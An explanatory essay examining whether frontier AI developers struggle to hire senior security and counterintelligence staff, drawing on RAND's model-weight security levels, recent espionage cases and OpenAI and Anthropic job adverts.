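# Why frontier AI developers struggle to hire senior security staff

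## What do AI developers protect, and from whom?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Like any large technology company, each needs a security team to keep intruders out of its networks and buildings, and to find the ones who get in. A retailer mostly defends itself against criminals who want money, but an AI developer also holds things that a foreign intelligence service might spend years trying to get. Defending against such a service is a speciality within the security profession. Whether developers struggle to hire senior people for this work, and why, depends a good deal on what the work involves.

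### Model weights and algorithmic insights

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called model weights. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model's output is good. The weights are the product of everything the developer spent on data, chips and research. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, published a study of model-weight security that later work has built on. The study (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

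A thief who copies the weights pays none of that. According to RAND, the only other things the thief needs are the computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. The thief can then run the copy anywhere, without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

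People in the field treat a stolen copy of a model as a complete loss because the developer cannot recall it, switch it off or see who uses it, even though the developer still has its own copy and can go on selling access to it. By 2024 RAND had identified one clear case, and perhaps a second, of a leading model leaking beyond recall, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. A stolen model loses value as newer ones overtake it, which is the only partial remedy. Partly for that reason, the Cipher Brief opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the most valuable models to steal are those still in testing or kept for the developer's own research.

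Weights have two properties that help the defender. They run to terabytes, so copying them out takes time and gives someone a chance to notice. And most people who use a model never need to read the weights, because they can work through an interface that returns only answers. Some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable.

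*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic insights as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight may amount to a few lines of code. It can be found in source code, documents, chat messages and experimental systems, and in the memories of the people who worked on it. An employee can pass it on in a brief conversation, and a visitor can read it off a screen. RAND noted in 2024 that an engineer can memorize a model's architecture and leave with it, and that far more people need to know the architecture than need access to the weights.

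It is not obvious whether stealing the weights or the insights does more damage. The weights give a thief one finished model. A thief who has only the insights still needs chips and data to train a model, but can use those insights in every later model too.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' central remedy is compartmentalisation, which means that few people know a whole insight and each person knows only what their job requires. They think a developer might need isolated facilities, intensive staff vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication to defend against the most capable states. This affects hiring because an engineer who can secure a storage cluster is not necessarily good at deciding which colleague should know what.

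### Attackers and levels of protection

RAND sorts attacks into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the resources and skills behind them. It pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, which is the protection a system needs to stop attacks of that grade.

| Attack grade | Who is behind it | Protection needed | A concrete attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who fire at everyone and aim at no one | SL1 | A hobbyist who runs the Metasploit toolkit against unpatched websites |
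| OC2 | Professionals who take opportunities as they come, with moderate effort | SL2 | The SamSam ransomware crew, which used flaws that were years old |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | SL3 | The Lapsus$ group, which stole source code from Microsoft |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | SL4 | Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign |
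| OC5 | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most | SL5 | The team behind the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme |

The attackers in the last column are illustrations. RAND cites most of these cases but does not grade them. Salt Typhoon comes from *25 Years After 9/11*, where Seth Jones describes it as an operation for long-term surveillance and intelligence gathering. RAND grades operations rather than organisations, so an agency that usually runs OC4 operations may mount an OC5 operation when its government wants something badly enough.

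The levels are cumulative, and each step up is larger than the last. A system at SL3 has two independent layers of defence, one at SL4 has four, and one at SL5 has eight. RAND is more cautious about the highest level, writing that systems at the first four "can likely thwart" attacks of their grade, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet possible, and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

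This scale rests on interviews with 32 experts, eight of them senior security staff at frontier AI companies, and RAND's scores for what each grade of attacker can do are rough averages of their opinions. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scale is therefore useful as a shared vocabulary but least reliable for nation-state attackers. Secrecy is part of the reason, since many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

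The least skilled attackers on the scale have become more capable since 2024. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that AI as of April 2026 makes offensive hacking much more accessible than the language models of 2025 did, even to people without special expertise. An amateur today may be able to do things that RAND's experts associated with professionals.

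RAND counted 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Attackers have used the vast majority of them in the real world. Many are ordinary computer security problems, such as unpatched software and guessed passwords, but the list also includes bribery, extortion, tampering with a supplier's equipment, wiretaps and armed break-ins. One attack uses a $180 USB cable that gives the attacker full remote control of a device. Another, "candidate placement", is relevant to anyone who hires in a hurry, because the attacker gets his own person hired.

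RAND finds that eight of the 38 vectors are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a team that has only defended against criminals may never have encountered them. Even some senior security experts, RAND adds, do not know about certain tools that states have, or assume that those tools cannot work. RAND also finds that effort in one category does not make up for a gap in another. A developer with superb software security but no defence against a bribed technician is still vulnerable, so it needs several kinds of specialist at once.

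### The jobs in a security team

RAND lists protective measures and not job titles, but the measures sort fairly naturally into six jobs.

Infrastructure and hardware security engineers build the systems that store the weights. They encrypt the weights, manage the keys, and cut down the software that handles the weights so that little is left to attack. At SL4, they no longer trust software at the critical points, so they use hardware to limit how fast data can leave. They also work on confidential computing, which protects data inside a processor while a program is using it. RAND's experts disagreed about much else, but they overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as the next step.

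Detection and response staff assume that an attacker will get through. They log every sensitive interaction, set alarms for unusual behaviour, plant honeypots (decoys that no honest user has reason to touch) and remove intruders. From SL2 upwards, RAND calls for qualified people to be available at all times, which in practice means hiring several people to cover one post in shifts. Threat intelligence analysts tell them which groups are active, what tools those groups use and what they are after.

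Insider risk is the danger that an employee or contractor steals, leaks or sabotages, willingly or under pressure. RAND leaves insiders out of its SL2 threat model, though it warns that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. It asks for an insider threat programme starting at SL3, and at SL4 it adds occasional integrity tests for employees and vetting of investors. Much of this is counterintelligence, which means detecting and stopping spies, including those who try to recruit the company's own people. People with this skill probably learned it outside software engineering.

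Physical security staff guard data centres and offices and search for hidden devices. The red team attacks its own employer, with permission, to find weaknesses before anyone else does. RAND recommends an elite outside team for SL3, with substantial funding and access to designs and code. For SL4, it expects the company's own security team to be able to discover zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about.

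Someone in any of these jobs is senior when they can design or lead a defence with little supervision, which typically takes eight or more years of relevant work. A junior analyst investigates alerts, while a senior one decides what should trigger them and is accountable if that decision is wrong. Years of work alone are not enough, however. At SL3, RAND asks for concrete experience with advanced persistent threats, which are skilled intruders, often working for a state, who stay inside a network for a long time. At SL4, it asks for more of that experience and for a security team with the authority to refuse when other parts of the company want to trade security away, which requires someone researchers and executives will listen to.

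Many people with "security" in their job title at an AI developer work on something other than protecting the company. Some build AI tools that help customers find software flaws and test their networks. Others try to stop users from misusing the models. Developers may hire both groups from the same talent pool as the staff who defend the company, but neither group does much to prevent theft of the model weights. The distinction is less clear when a developer tries out its security product on its own network. Anyone using job adverts or headcount to judge how well a developer defends itself needs to exclude these people first.

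### Espionage cases and warnings

The public record of spying on AI developers is short, and its cases differ a lot in how firmly anyone has established them.

In 2023 an intruder compromised OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of how the company designed its AI systems, according to the Cipher Brief. The intruder did not take model weights. The Cipher Brief does not attribute the intrusion to any government, so the incident is evidence that an outsider could reach such material, but not much evidence about whether states were trying to.

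In the firmest case, a federal grand jury indicted Google engineer Linwei (Leon) Ding on four counts of stealing trade secrets about AI, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*. Prosecutors alleged that he was secretly working for two China-based companies. David Feith's written testimony to Congress, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, reports that a jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and trade-secret theft involving more than 2,000 pages of confidential information. Ding was an employee, the kind of attacker that RAND places in OC3.

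The most recent case is still before the courts. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco on about 30 September 2026. It was plugged into the back of a television and wrapped in toilet paper, and OpenAI determined it had been there for about two days. On 9 October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had worked for the company as an engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors allege that he planted the device and have charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, not with espionage.

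In a memo asking the court to keep him in custody, prosecutors also alleged that he had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, and that he held a one-way ticket there for 12 October, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. On 24 November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond, according to CNBC reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). His lawyer said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted to finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or acted as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence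 was assuming, without support, that the investigation was over.

Encrypting the weights would not have protected against the device, regardless of who planted it or why. The executives who met in that room discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with government, all of which can leak through conversation. RAND's SL3 measures include routine sweeps for unauthorised devices, but RAND lists them for the places that hold the weights, which do not normally include executive meeting rooms.

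Former officials had warned Congress about such targets on 21 July, at a House Intelligence Committee (2026) hearing on whether the intelligence agencies are equipped for the threats of the next 25 years. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, told the members that if you are China's Ministry of State Security today, "you're looking at frontier model companies" (Defense One, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, argued that counterterrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies in American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said that the range of counterintelligence targets had widened and now especially included private companies. Jones, another witness, described Chinese hacking of American companies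 as a way to skip the slow research and development behind new technologies.

These judgements come from people with long experience, from both parties' administrations. They are good evidence about motive but weaker evidence about what has already been stolen, since none of the remarks that Defense One reported describes a state stealing a frontier model's weights. Feith, who testified to the same committee at a separate hearing, said that no private company can match the capabilities and intelligence of the states it faces, and urged the government to share classified warnings with developers and help them vet staff. Defense One noted in July that the White House has told national security agencies to help safeguard American AI but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for it like the one it ordered for quantum research.

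## What shows that senior security posts are hard to fill?

AI developers have no government framework to rely on, so they have to hire their own people to catch spies. Press reports have begun to say that they are failing to do so. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026; roughly, "A million a year: Silicon Valley giants rush to hire mole hunters") reported that OpenAI and Anthropic still could not find recruits despite the salaries on offer. That may be true, but the public evidence is weaker than the article implies.

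A labour shortage exists when posts stay vacant at the going wage, which is what other employers pay for similar work. A company that offers less may have empty posts even when there is no shortage. A fast-growing company will also have open posts all the time, because even an easy hire takes weeks.

When a post is hard to fill, it tends to stay vacant for a long time, and employers tend to raise the pay for the same job. They also tend to lower their requirements, swap one requirement for another that more people can meet, and recruit from places they used to ignore. Each of these can happen for other reasons, so they are stronger evidence when several occur for the same post.

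### Falkenberg's testimony

Huxiu bases its claim on comments Christopher Falkenberg made to Reuters in November 2026. Falkenberg is a former US Secret Service agent who is now president of Insite Risk Management. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) quotes him at more length than Huxiu does. "Demand outstrips the supply of people with relevant experience," Falkenberg said. He added in the same interview that AI firms had "snapped up a lot of security talent", and that some very sophisticated people from government were now thinking about security for them.

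These remarks are consistent, because a company can hire a lot of people and still want more. As a made-up example, suppose 100 people have the right experience, AI developers want 60 of them, and all other employers together want 90. The developers offer more and hire 55. They have hired more than half of the qualified people but still have five empty posts, while the other employers have 45 people left to fill 90 posts.

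In this example, the shortage is severe but barely affects the AI developers. Falkenberg did not say which employers could not fill their posts, so his remarks fit this example about as well as one in which the developers are struggling badly. Huxiu chose the second reading and presented it as what he had said.

Other employers are looking for the same kind of person. Ma notes that Nvidia has also been hiring for counterintelligence, and that ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, wants an intelligence officer in Taiwan. But the developers do succeed in hiring. The workforce data company Revelio Labs counted more counterintelligence recruits at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 than in 2025.

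Falkenberg is well placed to know this market, but he is only one person, and Ma repeats no figures from his comments to Reuters. He also runs a risk management firm, so he has some interest in describing security talent as scarce.

### How long posts stay open

The post with the longest public hiring record is at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Senior Global Security Investigator* (2026) describes someone who leads months-long investigations into employees, outside attackers and suppliers. OpenAI was advertising the post on a job board by early July 2025. It was using the present list of requirements by that August, and the same list appeared in the February 2026 advert and on a government careers board on 30 May 2026. In November, according to Ma, Reuters found OpenAI still looking for a senior global security investigator.

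That makes sixteen months, but OpenAI probably wasn't trying to fill a single vacancy, so this isn't strong evidence of a shortage. The February advert covers four cities and several salary ranges, which suggests that OpenAI uses it to hire more than one person. In a neighbouring advert, *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response*, OpenAI explicitly asks for both mid-level and senior candidates. Employers often keep an advert like this up permanently and hire from it whenever someone good applies. Job boards also copy adverts from one another and may leave them up after the employer has stopped looking.

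Anthropic also advertised a threat intelligence post repeatedly, though over a shorter period. Anthropic's *Security Engineer* (2026) dates from April, a job board still listed it around September, and Reuters found the company advertising for a threat-intelligence security engineer in November. Anthropic's adverts set no deadline and say that it accepts applications on a rolling basis, so seven months online is weak evidence by itself that the post was hard to fill.

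Some posts do close. OpenAI no longer accepts applications for its 2024 post *Open Source Insider Risk Investigator*, according to a notice on the listing. It may have filled the post or dropped it.

Vetting can also prolong a vacancy when there are plenty of applicants. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's stock market filing, in which the company says people have targeted it by seeking jobs under false identities, and that it expects this to continue. This is the "candidate placement" attack on RAND's list. A developer that takes it seriously will vet applicants slowly, especially those who would investigate everyone else.

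### Requirements and pay

Huxiu reports that OpenAI advertised in 2024 for an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience, and in 2026 for a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance. It concludes that ordinary investigators no longer meet OpenAI's needs.

Job adverts show that the senior post requires more experience than two of OpenAI's investigator posts. OpenAI's *Technical Insider Risk Investigator* advert, which a job board dates to August 2024, lists a minimum of three years and does not mention a clearance. By around January 2025, its *Insider Risk Investigator* advert listed a minimum of five. The senior post requires at least eight years in counterintelligence, insider risk, forensics or a related field.

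However, Huxiu is wrong about the clearance. OpenAI lists "An active US security clearance, or willingness and eligibility to obtain one" among the things that would help a candidate thrive in the job, so someone who has never held a clearance can apply. For the more senior post of *Global Detection and Response Lead*, OpenAI also wants either a Top Secret clearance or the willingness and eligibility to get one, along with ten or more years in cybersecurity.

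The rise from three years to eight suggests, if anything, that there was no shortage, because an employer that cannot fill a post at three years' experience does not normally respond by asking for eight. The two jobs are also different. The 2024 investigator was to analyse unusual activity and help stop data leaking out. The senior investigator runs long cases that may involve hacking, physical access and human sources all at once, and is supposed to bring deep knowledge of geopolitical threats. OpenAI has also kept hiring below that level, and its insider threat engineers need only five years' experience. It therefore seems to have added a senior tier on top of the ordinary one. That increases demand for experienced people and could cause a shortage, but it is not evidence that one already exists.

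Anthropic's adverts are stronger evidence, because the company has changed the terms of what looks like the same job. Its advert for an *Insider Risk Investigator* was online in early 2025, and one for an *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical & Human Intelligence* was online by April 2026. Anthropic advertised the second post again in August 2026.

| Version | Experience in investigations or a related field | Experience of investigative interviews | Offices |
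|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early 2025 | 8+ years | No number of years | San Francisco, New York, Seattle |
| Anthropic, by April 2026 | 8+ years | 5+ years | San Francisco, New York, Seattle |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 5–8 years | 3–5 years | Boston, New York, Washington |

Anthropic first raised the years of experience it asked for and then lowered them. It had already made the cut in a version of the posting for its original three offices, so the move to new cities was not the cause. Over the same period the company raised the salary range by about 11%, and it kept the higher range when it reduced the years. It now offers the same money for less experience, as employers do when they cannot get enough people on the old terms.

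Anthropic may instead have filled its senior posts and moved on to the next tier down. "5–8 years" looks like a job grade with a minimum and a maximum, and the newer versions add the sorting of automated alerts, which is usually junior work. The unchanged salary is evidence against this, since a lower grade would normally pay less, but it doesn't rule it out. In August Anthropic also began requiring at least one to two years in the private sector, which excludes anyone coming straight from a government agency. A company desperate for applicants would be unlikely to add that requirement.

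Anthropic began hiring for threat intelligence by looking for someone to lead it. Its advert *Principal Threat Intelligence Lead*, online by February 2026, required at least 15 years of building such programmes at large companies and "immense industry connections", close enough to hear when another company gets hacked. Anthropic also wanted a record of recruiting and keeping elite analysts "in a competitive market". Neither company comes much closer than this in its adverts to admitting that these people are hard to hire.

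The April posting was for an engineer on the team with five or more years' experience, deep knowledge of particular state-backed or criminal groups, and contacts in the field. Anthropic did not ask for a security clearance. A June version, Anthropic's *Senior/Staff Security Engineer, Threat Intelligence*, describes the job in nearly the same words but no longer specifies years of experience and makes contacts a preference rather than a requirement.

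The drop from 15 years to five is not evidence of a shortage, because a company that wants a team needs both a leader and more junior staff. The June changes are more likely to be evidence of one. But Anthropic had also sorted the list under new headings for minimum and preferred qualifications, so the human resources department could have been reorganizing it. Knowledge of specific attackers, surely the hardest requirement to meet, stayed compulsory.

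### Where developers look for recruits

Constantin, summarising a Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles monitoring its own staff. In August 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security.

Software companies rarely hire people from intelligence agencies, but those agencies are the obvious place to recruit for this job. These hires are therefore better evidence of the kind of work developers now want done than of any failure to find people elsewhere. The better-known recruits do not fill staff posts. For example, the former National Security Agency director Paul Nakasone sits on OpenAI's board, and the former CIA deputy director David Cohen sits on an advisory council at Anthropic.

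OpenAI's *Senior Global Security Investigator* (2026) is a copy of a job advert on a government careers board. The board may well have copied it automatically, since it appears among adverts for prison officers and event guards and gives "Government Careers" as the company. The listing may therefore not mean that OpenAI was trying to reach civil servants.

In June 2026, Meta instead hired leading figures from the start-up Virtue AI as a group. According to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026), AI companies were putting more effort into "agentic security", which concerns AI systems that act on a user's behalf. That is a different speciality from protecting model weights from spies. In March, Meta had also hired the team behind Dreamer, a start-up that helps people build AI agents, so it seems to recruit this way for jobs outside security too.

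### What developers do not publish

Three figures would largely settle whether senior security posts are hard to fill, but no developer publishes any of them. Time to hire, measured from the opening of a post to an accepted offer, would show whether an advert is for one post that stays empty or brings in a recruit every month. The vacancy rate, the share of funded posts that are empty, would show whether teams are short-handed or just growing. The number of refused offers would help to show why posts are hard to fill. If most candidates refuse, suitable people exist but something about the job puts them off, whereas a company that rarely finds anyone worth an offer faces a shortage of suitable people.

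Even a full set of adverts could not replace these numbers, because an advert does not show how many people the employer means to hire from it, how many applied, or whether the person hired met the stated requirements. Anthropic tells candidates for some of these posts that they need not have all the skills listed, so the requirements are less strict than they look.

There are probably too few people with counterintelligence experience for all the employers who want them. Falkenberg's testimony suggests this, as does the number of companies hiring for this work at once. It is plausible but unproven that AI developers' own senior security posts stay empty for lack of candidates. The best evidence is a single post at Anthropic for which the pay rose and the required experience later fell, but something other than a shortage could explain those changes.

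The evidence is also narrow. It comes almost entirely from OpenAI and Anthropic, and from people who investigate insiders, track attackers or respond to intrusions. It has almost no bearing on how hard it is to hire the engineers who would build the hardened storage and confidential computing that RAND calls for. Those posts could be much easier or much harder to fill.

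## Why do so few people have experience against nation-state attackers?

Few security professionals have worked for an intelligence service or against a foreign one. RAND (2024) recommends that a security team at SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, include at least one person with hands-on experience of state attackers. At SL4, which is meant to stop state-backed groups, it recommends at least ten, whose combined experience covers both attack and defence. Five developers at SL4 would need only about fifty such people between them. But these people are hard to find because most companies never knowingly face a state attacker, and many of the people who do face them work in secret.

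### What changes when the attacker is a state

Most corporate defenders face criminals, who tend to give up on a well-defended company and rob an easier one. A state that wants a particular model can't get its weights from anyone else, so it has a reason to keep trying. Each attempt may also cost the state much less than the defender expects, because it has often paid for its tools already and can use them many times. In an example from RAND, a defender estimates that a new flaw in the Chrome browser would cost an attacker $500,000 to buy or develop.

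The defender therefore has to assume that the attacker is already inside. An ordinary security team spends much of its time answering alarms, many of which go off only when something resembles a known attack. An attacker with a zero-day may not set any of them off. So the team also has to do threat hunting, which means guessing what an intruder might be doing, such as using an administrator's account while that administrator is asleep, and searching weeks of records for signs of it.

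Intruders can stay hidden for a long time. In 2020 Russian intelligence got into many organisations through an update to SolarWinds' network software, and about nine months passed before the security firm FireEye found the intruders in its own network. RAND writes that most state-grade intruders persist for years before discovery, but the claim is weakly supported because the study RAND cites measured how long zero-days last, not how long intruders stay hidden.

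States also tamper with equipment. At SL5, RAND wants staff to inspect devices about once a week for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables. From SL4 upwards, it wants the code inside all hardware audited, and it describes network cards and GPUs (the chips that run AI models) as a particularly large gap.

Spies also target a company's own people. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, said that a spy rarely begins by asking for company secrets. The first contact may come at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app, and the target may be the boss. Ma reports that Jensen Huang lost his post as Nvidia's chief executive in a scandal over an affair, which he admitted in November 2026, with a woman suspected of spying for China. China has denied any espionage, and Nvidia's board does not think anyone compromised the company's secrets. O'Neill warned that an executive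 may be too emotionally invested to listen by the time a security professional raises concerns. An engineer who has spent a career on firewalls has had little practice raising such concerns with an executive.

Attackers other than states can also recruit insiders. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human-intelligence threats as highly feasible for every grade of attacker, including amateurs. But states have more ways to apply pressure. RAND cites a press report that Russia forced Ukrainians to spy by threatening to kill their families. Constantin reports that Anthropic warns in its stock market filing that state-backed actors could pressure its staff after they are hired.

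### One attack, from foothold to stolen weights

A state that wants the weights of a developer's unreleased model could start by hacking the personal computer of an engineer who sometimes works from home. The breach of LastPass, which makes a password manager, started in much the same way. The attackers exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after the software's maker had fixed it. To stop this first step, the developer needs a security engineer who can keep personal computers away from company systems, and a threat intelligence analyst who knows which groups are approaching AI staff and how.

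The intruders now wait, collecting passwords and gradually taking over accounts with more rights, until the company's systems can't distinguish them from the engineer. A threat hunter then has to find them. A good one knows how that state's hackers usually behave and what a normal day looks like for the engineer. Learning what is normal is hard at an AI developer, where researchers run odd experiments and move very large files as part of their job.

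The interface to the weights returns only answers, so the intruders propose a small change to its code and approve it themselves overnight from a second stolen account. RAND's SL4 measures include a delay, for example 24 hours, between proposing such a change and deploying it, so that several people have a chance to see it. Someone still has to recognise that the change is harmful. RAND notes that code that reads out one weight at a time looks innocent, but a thief can run it repeatedly to collect them all. The reviewer needs to understand both software security and how researchers use models.

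If the change goes through, the intruders still have to get the copy out. A one-terabyte model would take a little over two hours to send over an ordinary gigabit connection. RAND describes a server that limits outgoing data to 400 kilobytes an hour, and at that rate the same file would take about 285 years. A thief could shorten this by compressing the weights or taking only part of them, so RAND advises defenders to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size. Sending a tenth of the file would still take about 28 years. The hardware limit that RAND asks for at SL4 could be a cable that can't carry data any faster. Building this takes a hardware security engineer who also knows how much data the researchers legitimately need.

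A state that fails to break in over the network can try to recruit an insider instead, such as a technician with debts and a key to the data centre. Counterintelligence staff try to find that technician first, and colleagues are often their best source. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data out, which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases. Limiting what any one employee can access also helps. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers drew that lesson from the recording device at OpenAI.

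Each of these specialists sees only part of the attack. Three different teams may notice an odd login, a strange code change and a nervous technician, each in a different month. A senior person with experience of state operations is most likely to suspect that the three are connected.

### Where people learn the work

Many people with this experience start in government. Signals-intelligence agencies collect information by intercepting communications and breaking into computers, so they teach people to attack. The best known are the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States, GCHQ in Britain and Unit 8200 of the Israeli military. Counterintelligence services such as the FBI and Britain's MI5 teach people to catch spies. A former NSA hacker can explain how they would have broken into an AI developer's systems. A former FBI agent may never have configured a server, but knows how to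 question an employee who may be selling secrets.

Israel trains people fastest. Unit 8200 relies heavily on conscripts, and many leave in their early twenties with several years of practice. The American and British agencies rely more on career staff, who tend to leave later.

A few technology companies learned from being attacked, and Google is the standard example. In January 2010 it announced that it had detected an attack from China the month before, that the attackers had stolen intellectual property, and that at least twenty other large companies had also been targeted. RAND attributes the attack, known as Operation Aurora, to targeted phishing, meaning deceptive messages written for particular people. Corporate networks at the time generally trusted any machine inside them, so an intruder on one laptop could reach many other systems.

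Over the following years, Google rebuilt its internal systems to check the user and device on every request, wherever it comes from. Google called the design BeyondCorp, and the general term is zero trust. RAND now asks for some version of it at every level, with stricter standards at each step from SL1 to SL4. Anyone can read about the design, but far fewer people have moved a large company over to it while unsure whether the attackers had gone. Google DeepMind presumably benefits from having those people in the same company, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had to recruit from outside.

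Incident-response firms such as Mandiant and CrowdStrike help companies that have found an intruder. Their staff may see more state intrusions in a year than an in-house defender sees in a career. But they usually leave once the intruder is out, so they get less practice at running a defence for years and working with impatient colleagues.

Defence contractors' engineers build isolated networks and guarded rooms for classified work. At SL5, RAND asks for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for some of its most secret material, and these engineers are among the few people outside government who have built anything like it.

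### How large the pool might be

Secrecy makes these people hard to count, but some published numbers give a sense of scale. RAND cites a Washington Post report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. It also cites a 2020 Defense Department budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations, with another $2.6 billion for training. That money must pay for thousands of people. Even excluding those in support jobs, far more than fifty people have some experience of how states attack.

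Each requirement an employer adds shrinks the pool of candidates. If 10,000 people had hands-on experience against nation-state attackers and one in five of them could lead a defence, that would leave 2,000. If one in ten of those also understood large computing clusters, 200 would remain, and if a quarter of the 200 were willing to move to an AI developer, that would leave 50. I have no evidence for any of these proportions, and halving any one of them would halve the final number.

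The numbers are invented, but they show how the requirements can reduce thousands of candidates to a few dozen. Because a team can combine people with different strengths, the requirements narrow the choice of team leaders most.

### Why the pool grows slowly

Ordinary defenders learn a lot from published accounts of attacks, but governments and victims publish few accounts of state operations. This affects even RAND's experts, who gave fairly similar answers about how feasible ordinary hacking methods were but very different ones about wiretaps, break-ins, supply chain attacks and recruited spies. Secrecy also makes hiring harder. Someone who stopped a state operation while at an agency often can't describe it in a job interview, so employers have more trouble telling an expert from someone who only sounds like one.

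Practice is also scarce, because real intrusions can't be arranged for training and defenders learn only from the ones that somebody detects. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, but that the most capable states run only a handful of top-priority ones. Very few defenders can have followed one of those from start to finish. Experience builds up where intrusions are frequent, so the same few agencies and firms keep producing the experts. AI developers may eventually produce experts too. If states target developers as heavily as former officials believe, today's mid-level staff will have this experience in a few years.

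Even people with the right background have a lot to learn at an AI developer. An agency can protect a secret by isolating it, but a developer has to serve customers from the same weights it is protecting. RAND thinks popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict security review because they depend on so much other software. Popular tools for debugging and studying how models work give their users full access to the weights. A newcomer from an agency may want to ban those tools, but needs to know enough about research to offer alternatives.

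*Securing AI from exfiltration*, a call for applicants to a leadership programme, lists experience building SL5 environments as a relevant background. Since SL5 was still out of reach in 2024, anyone who comes close to having that experience probably gained it on government systems. One suggested project is to adapt national security methods to how a frontier developer works, which is a sign that few people have worked in both settings.

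### Who has moved to AI developers

According to Ma, Revelio Labs counted 33 counterintelligence hires at Anthropic in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025. OpenAI went from nine to 22 over the same period, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Revelio counted people by the job they were hired to do, so the figures don't show how many came from an intelligence agency.

Aristedes Mahairas, who joined OpenAI from the FBI in August 2025, is the clearest case of an experienced official taking an operational job. Constantin does not name or count OpenAI's CIA hires or Anthropic's intelligence recruits, so their seniority and any experience working against hackers are unknown.

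Some of the developers' new precautions resemble those in secure government buildings. OpenAI has put up "tented spaces" and turnstiles in its offices, Constantin writes, and Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other staff, where even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The new recruits may have influenced these measures, but the companies could also have copied them from defence contractors.

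The most famous recruits, such as Paul Nakasone at OpenAI and David Cohen at Anthropic, are directors or advisers. Dave Luber, a former NSA cybersecurity director, and the former senator Roy Blunt sit with Cohen on Anthropic's national security advisory council. They can explain to executives what states can do and argue for a bigger security budget. But they don't hunt for intruders or question engineers, so they do little of the work meant for RAND's ten experienced people.

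Companies also hire former officials to win business, and these hires do not make model weights harder to steal. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (roughly, "The AI sector's rush for intelligence veterans"; 2026) reports that AI companies are recruiting former agency chiefs who can secure public contracts and reassure the administration. In *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, Rogelberg (2026) links OpenAI's hiring of Dan Driscoll, two months after he resigned as Army Secretary, to its growing defence business.

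### Did cuts at US agencies enlarge the supply?

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, had lost about 1,000 people, nearly a third of its staff, by early June 2025, according to *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far* (Geller, 2025). *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) gave almost the same total fourteen months later. Most of those who left were therefore on the job market well before the end of 2025, and some of them must have known how state hackers work.

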